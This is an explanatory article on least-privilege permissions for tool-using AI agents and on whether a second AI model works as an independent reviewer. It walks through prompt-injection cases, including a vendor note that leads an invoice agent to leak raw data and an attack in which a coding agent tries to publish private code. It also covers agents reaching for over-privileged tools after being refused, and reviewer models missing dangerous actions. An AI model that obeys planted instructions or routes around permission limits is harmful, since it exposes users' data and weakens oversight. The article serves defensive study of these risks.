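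When an agent's permissions are too narrow for its task, someone has to grant more access, either in advance or when the agent asks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends judging a least-privilege system by its wrongful refusals, delays and burden on users, as well as the attacks it prevents.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

The paper on elastic least privilege also cites Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure comes from a single sentence in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026. Anthropic doesn't say in the article how many users or prompts it counted, over what period, or what the agent was asking to do.

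A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 93% of requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 93% of requests. To measure carelessness, we need to know how often users approve dangerous requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) provides better evidence. It gives a higher approval rate, 97%, and reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task. At some point during the task, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

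This is much stronger evidence of approval fatigue, though it has weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, in which a language model, instead of the user, reviews actions. That model blocked 89% of the same commands. In the March tests it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted.

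Tired users also grant broader permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. A company that begins with narrow permissions and many prompts may therefore end up with broad permissions that nobody planned.

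*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, a prompt showed the command but didn't explain what it would do to the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust.

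### Better prompts and fewer prompts

A more informative prompt helps, but takes longer to read. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case much like the invoice assistant. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. An instruction hidden in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, then ask to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

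The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
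| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The best prompt more than halved unsafe approvals and doubled the time per decision. An accounts clerk with 100 requests a day would spend about 55 minutes reviewing them instead of 27, and could still approve roughly a quarter of the unsafe ones. The difference between the last two prompts may be due to chance. Unsafe requests would also be much rarer in a real office, where a clerk might be less alert.

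Another way to save attention is to let users set rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" separately for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

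The rules reduced prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than people who reviewed every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. People had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The group also hadn't reliably saved time once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules. The study compared whole designs, so it doesn't explain why this group approved more overreach.

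### Agents that choose the stronger tool

Even when an agent stays within its permissions, it may use more authority than a job needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens. In one of its examples, an agent that has to answer a question about a calendar can use either a tool that reads only the calendar or a broader one that also opens the user's email and files.

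Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios. Each offers three ordinary tools and three with more privilege than the task needs, and any of the six can do the job. The first call to an ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were below 10%. All eleven are older than today's leading models, and the tools were simulated, so the rates don't reliably show how often a current product would overreach.

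Tool failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in only five scenarios, but in 13 it switched to one after a single ordinary tool failed, and in 35 it switched after two failed. A permission refusal might have a similar effect, since *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route when someone denies a request. Narrowing the payment agent's usual tool would therefore achieve little if it stayed connected to a broader tool that can also make payments.

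General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues tested two models trained with another team's method to refuse harmful requests. The rate of over-privileged choices fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training specifically on privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

### Calculating the smallest set of permissions

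A company can calculate what each job needs and block everything else, rather than rely on the agent's restraint. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this with OAuth scopes, the named bundles of operations that services such as Gmail already use to grant access.

1. The agent submits a plan that lists the operations it wants to perform.
2. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every operation in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows.
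3. If the user hasn't already granted those scopes, the system asks the user to allow them always, for this session or once, or to refuse.
4. A checker compares each call with the granted scopes. It adds the user's real credential only if they allow the call, so the agent never holds that credential.

Let x(v) be 1 if the solver chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises

sum of cost(v) × x(v) over all scopes v,

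while making sure that at least one chosen scope covers each operation.

Picking the narrowest scope for each operation separately can give a worse answer. Suppose a plan has two operations. Scope A covers the first and allows three operations in total, scope B covers the second and also allows three, and scope C covers both and allows four. Choosing separately gives A and B, whose totals add up to six, while the solver chooses C, which allows four.

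The researchers tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, with requests written by a language model. It added 1–6% to the running time, not counting the time users would take to answer prompts. They also checked commercial products with its solver and found six connectors that had more permissions than they needed. In 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 operations when 32 would have been enough for its tools. The excess included deleting email, although the product advertised only reading. OpenAI may have changed the connector since.

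To estimate the burden on users, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use. Between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. MiniScope assumes that users make sound decisions about these requests, but Anthropic's experiment with paid testers gives reason to doubt that.

The calculation is also only as precise as the scopes. Permission to send email usually covers every recipient. If the invoice assistant's plan already includes reading the accounts and writing to a supplier, MiniScope wouldn't stop it from sending the supplier the list of open accounts. The researchers acknowledge this limit and leave systems with several agents to future work.

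There may not be a single smallest set of permissions, either. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that two sets can both be minimal although neither contains the other. One set might let the ledger agent read everything about a single supplier, while another might let it read only the unpaid balance of every supplier. The company can't determine which would be worse to leak by counting the operations each set allows.

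### Elastic least privilege

The proposal for elastic least privilege, published in October 2026, lets an agent's authority grow and then shrink during a task. The agent starts with a small baseline, such as reading the invoice in front of it, and can request more within an envelope its owner set in advance. A ceiling forbids certain combinations of authority, including having all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two at once: processing untrusted input, accessing private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Each extra permission is a lease that expires. In the paper's example, leases last 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.

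Extra authority also uses up a budget, which refills over time. If the budget reaches zero, the agent loses everything above its baseline. The cost per minute is

s × (sum of h × w over the extra permissions it holds).

Here w is the power of a permission, with suggested values of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which includes changing settings or other people's access. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests. The multiplier s depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination:

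s = 1 ÷ (1 − φ),

where φ is the share of that combination's properties the session already has. With one of the three risky properties, s is 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3), or 1.5. With two it is 3.

Suppose the invoice orchestrator asks for write access to a folder of draft letters, and the owner has decided that this access adds none of the three properties. The orchestrator has read a supplier's invoice, so the session already includes untrusted input. Leaving out the charge for repeated requests, the write access uses 1.5 × 3, or 4.5 budget units per minute. If the orchestrator has also read the ledger and then given up access to it, the session has two risky properties and the same permission uses 3 × 3, or 9 units per minute. A full 20-minute lease would use 90 units in the first case and 180 in the second, out of the 600-unit budget in the paper's example.

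Permission to pay the supplier is different because it adds the third property. An orchestrator that has read both the invoice and the ledger can't get that permission. Delegating the payment to a worker doesn't help, since workers share the session's properties. The company would have to approve an exception for each payment or build a trusted step that passes cleaned data, such as an order number and an amount, to a separate session. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* acknowledges that the ceiling can block legitimate work. For the invoice assistant, the ceiling would block the last step of nearly every successful job.

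Nobody has tested the full proposal. Its weights and budget are illustrative, and the paper leaves open how well the system would work. The budget limits how long an agent can hold extra authority, but not how much harm it can do in that time. A hijacked agent could also use up the budget to stop legitimate work.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested one part of the idea, which is to show the agent the cost of its choices. They ran eight models on ToolPrivBench after adding a privilege class and a 1-to-10 cost to each tool's description. The models were free to ignore this information.

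The labels mostly delayed the use of stronger tools. Qwen3.5-397B used a stronger tool too early in 19.1% of scenarios, down from 38.4%. But the share in which it tried every ordinary tool first and then used a stronger one rose by 15.1 points, even though retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. Combining the labels with an instruction to prefer least privilege did more, raising the share of tasks this model completed without any stronger tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

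Caution can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Without labels or the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a stronger tool too early in only 1.5% of scenarios, but it completed just 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Parkinson and colleagues note that stopping may be the safer outcome, although it counts as a failure on the benchmark.

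### Reading a lot and changing little

An orchestrator may need a lot of information but little power to change anything. In *PEAR*, for example, the system completed more tasks when its read-only planner had a record of earlier steps. A designer can therefore take away an orchestrator's power to make payments or send messages and still let it see the job's progress.

But reading private data is a risk in itself. Yan classifies actions separately by what they do and by how sensitive the data is, because reading a bank record changes nothing but still exposes financial information. Elastic least privilege makes a similar distinction. It gives reading a low weight, but reading private data marks the session, and the mark remains after the permission ends because the model's context still contains the data.

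In the paper's simulated attack, a planted instruction makes a coding agent collect private code and try to publish it. The budget limits only how much the agent can read, and the agent gets access to eight private projects before it runs out. The ceiling stops the agent from publishing the code by blocking write access to a public project, even after the agent has lost access to the private ones.

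The invoice orchestrator could also work with less private data. To decide whether to pay, it needs to know whether the invoice matches an order, and the ledger agent could answer "match" or "no match" without sending any records. That would keep the list of open accounts out of the orchestrator's context, but it would also hide the reason for a mismatch, so an employee would have to look it up.

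## Can one AI model serve as an independent check on another?

Because people approve so many dangerous requests, Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second model approve requests in their coding agents. AuthorityLens counts such a reviewer as a separate participant, even if it closely resembles the agent it reviews. But the reviewer makes the system safer only if it catches errors the agent misses, and two models may make the same mistakes.

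### How often two reviewers both miss an error

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share p of bad payments. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss payments independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two reviewers each miss a fraction p of bad payments, chance alone would make both miss p² of them. Any overlap beyond that arises because some bad payments are hard for both to detect. If each reviewer misses 10%, both miss 1% when their errors are independent and 6.4% when the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.6.

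Dividing the formula by p gives p + ρ(1 − p), the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses. With the same numbers, this share is 64%, so a second reviewer that catches 90% of all bad payments would catch only 36% of those the first missed.

The second reviewer also adds false alarms, since either one can block a good payment. If each wrongly blocks 2% of good payments, the pair blocks between 2% and 4%.

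### Double-checking in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one. If conditions were otherwise the same, the second nurse missed about 71% of the errors the first had missed. The researchers behind the comparison doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically.

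*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to say that double-checking by nurses leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies that compared the two didn't define an independent check or measure whether nurses carried one out. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites the same review as showing that double-checking doesn't work, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

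A double check is independent when a second nurse works out the drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. If the first nurse gives the answer and the second confirms it, researchers call the check "primed". *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that hospital records may list both kinds as completed double checks.

Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses checked independently for only 36 of the 3,563 (1%), and in 92.5% of cases the first nurse primed the second. Among the doses that required a double check, double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors. Where the check was optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower for doses that nurses chose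 to double-check, which may reflect more careful nurses as well as the check itself. The study had too few independent checks to measure how well they work.

Simulations show that a double check can fail even when two people carry it out. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, the double check could have caught 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step without noticing the mistake. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff typically completed only one of the seven items on the double-check list. Common reasons for skipping checks on real wards include interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse.

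### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. A single cause can defeat several safeguards at once, or one safeguard can undermine the others, as when a new guard works for the attackers (common-mode error). Each guard may do less because others are on duty (social shirking). Managers who feel safer may also take more risks (overcompensation).

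*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Both works show that extra guards don't automatically help, but neither shows that they never do.

The most direct concern with AI reviewers is common-mode error, since the same misleading invoice could fool both models. The other problems can arise from how people respond to the added review. An employee may stop reading payment requests because a model has already approved them, or a company may raise its payment limit because it has added a reviewer.

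### Models share many of their errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 33%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when those came from different companies.

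These figures describe whether two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. Someone approving a payment can only say yes or no, so how often both models are wrong about the same case matters more. The paper also tested models as judges of other models' answers, which is closer to reviewing. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

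Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, including models from different developers.

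Those models are old, but more recent studies have measured the correlation directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt judged product labels for online shops. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. The last column below applies the formula to two reviewers that each miss 10%, rather than using the error rates from these studies.

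| Models | Task | Correlation of errors | Share both would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, seven families (Kohli) | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Same family (*SynthAVE*) | Product labels | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Different families (*SynthAVE*) | Product labels | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim) | Better of two general answers | 0.56 | 6.0% |
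| The same three models (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim) | Better of two answers in a safety dataset | 0.60 | 6.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on the general questions, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Kohli likewise found that model family made little difference. Pairs from the same family had a correlation only about 0.05 higher than other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. The gap is larger in *SynthAVE*, so using a model from a different family may help more on some tasks than others.

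Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem. If n reviewers have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For Kohli's nine models, this comes to 2.2. However many similar models a company adds, the figure can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ, or about 2.6 in this case. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with a prediction of about 0.02% for independent judges. Some of these errors are debatable, because people often disagreed about the same sentences. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent ones. Panels of people were roughly twice as independent as the models.

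Starting a new session with the same model doesn't remove the overlap either. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each model saw the answers in a fresh context, with no indication of which model had written them, but was still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written it.

### Whether a different model makes a better reviewer

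Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared review by one model with review by two, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the 150 errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

That result favours a different model, but GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4% of the errors in the 29 pieces where both reviews worked, which is not significantly worse than the mixed pair's rate. The scoring may also have disadvantaged Claude, because it compared keywords with descriptions written in Korean, and in one run Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English.

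Claude's and GPT-5.4's misses had a correlation of about 0.3, which is lower than most of the figures in the table, but the two models still missed the same 65 of the 150 errors, or 43%. Two independent reviewers with the same individual miss rates would have missed 36% in common.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence. Models read long records of coding agents at work and judged whether each agent had met a specific requirement, such as following a project's rules. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 85% and 89%, and their errors overlapped by only 20.6% on average. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

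Even this 20.6% overlap is more than chance would produce. Suppose it is the number of cases both models got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong. If each model is wrong about 13% of the time, independent errors would overlap by about 7%, and 20.6% implies a correlation of roughly 0.24 between the models' errors. The study's task is closer to an approver's job than exam questions are, since the models were checking what an agent had done against a stated requirement. Peng and colleagues also found that asking one model to vote several times helped up to about three to five votes. Further votes couldn't correct an error that the model made every time.

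A much weaker model might fail on different cases, but that doesn't necessarily make it a good reviewer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For reviewers with different miss rates p and q, the share both miss is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

The three leading models were wrong about 8% of the time on average, and the small ones about 34%. At those rates, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong in about 3.6% of cases, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. But the small model would also be wrong in about 30% of cases where the leading one was right. If it rejected good payments as often as it approved bad ones, the accounts department would have many false alarms to settle. In Song's experiment, the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash found only 20% of the planted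 errors per review, compared with 27% for Claude reviewing its own work in a fresh session.

### Error rates of reviewers in coding agents

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for the reviewers in their products. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, which checks actions that would leave the agent's sandbox.

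| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 11% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Synthetic actions that went further than the user wanted | 9.7% |
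| OpenAI, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections, in three categories | 0.7% |

The companies used different test cases, so these rates don't show which reviewer is better. OpenAI's miss rate rises from 0.7% to 9.8% when the test also includes attacks that delete or tamper with data, though Trębacz and colleagues considered many of the additional missed actions too minor to block. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests, so it interrupts little ordinary work. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of reviewer to ever provide firm guarantees.

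The 17% figure is the most useful for judging independence. The agent had attempted all 52 actions in real sessions, so the rate reflects any blind spots the agent and the reviewer share. The synthetic cases may not match the agent's own mistakes. But the 17% rate comes from a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. A payment reviewer could make the same mistake with an instruction to settle up with a supplier.

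Anthropic's reviewer is a Claude model, so its independence has to come mostly from limits on what it reads. It sees the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might sway it toward approving, or tool results, which might contain planted instructions. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool results in a test, the reviewer did worse at catching actions that went too far. Removing the user's messages as well made it miss fewer dangerous actions but also made it block things users had plainly asked for.

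More context can still help if it comes from a source other than the agent. After the safety company Apollo Research tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks, Anthropic gave the reviewer facts such as whether a code project was public or private, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

The reviewer also checks work as it passes between an orchestrator and its workers. A worker's reviewer would treat the orchestrator's instruction as the user's message, which would make almost any task look authorised. Anthropic therefore has the reviewer check the task when the orchestrator delegates it, while the reviewer can still compare it with the user's request. When the worker finishes, the reviewer examines everything the worker did. If something looks wrong, it adds a warning to the results but still passes them to the orchestrator.

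### Adding a person

A person seems a better candidate for an independent check, and Anthropic's August experiment lets us test this. The model missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers missed 910, and both missed the same 110. If their errors had been independent, that overlap would have been about 100, so the correlation between their errors was only about 0.09.

Adding the testers' decisions to the model's would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers' misses were nearly independent of the model's, but the testers missed so many commands that they caught only 6 of the 116 the model had missed.

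People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents. Some of those rejections will have more to do with taste than safety, but the difference suggests that users read plans more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

### Choosing a second approver for the invoice assistant

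The best second approver depends on which error the company wants to catch. If a forged invoice contains the wrong account number, two models that read the number from that invoice will probably both accept it, even if different developers built them. To catch this error, the second approver needs a different input, in this case the account number in the company's own register.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes a similar argument about code. A reviewer that sees only the code can check whether the code is internally consistent, but needs a separate specification to check whether it does what people wanted. For a payment, the order serves as the specification.

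A policy gate can compare the payment with the order and the register. It will miss errors that its rules don't cover, but persuasive text in an invoice won't make it miss more.

Some cases still need judgement, such as the earlier £900 payment with a credit deducted. A capable model from another developer could review these, provided it reads the credit note but not the orchestrator's explanation. A person could then approve the largest payments and any for which the gate and the model give different results. That should leave few enough for the person to read each one properly.

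The company can also measure whether its approvers are independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim recommend using a small set of cases with known answers to find the errors that judges share. Suppose the company plants 200 errors in old invoices, and the orchestrator and the approver each miss 20. If their misses are independent, they should miss about 2 of the same errors. If they miss 13 of the same errors, the correlation between their misses is about 0.6, and changing what the approver reads would probably help more than adding a third model.
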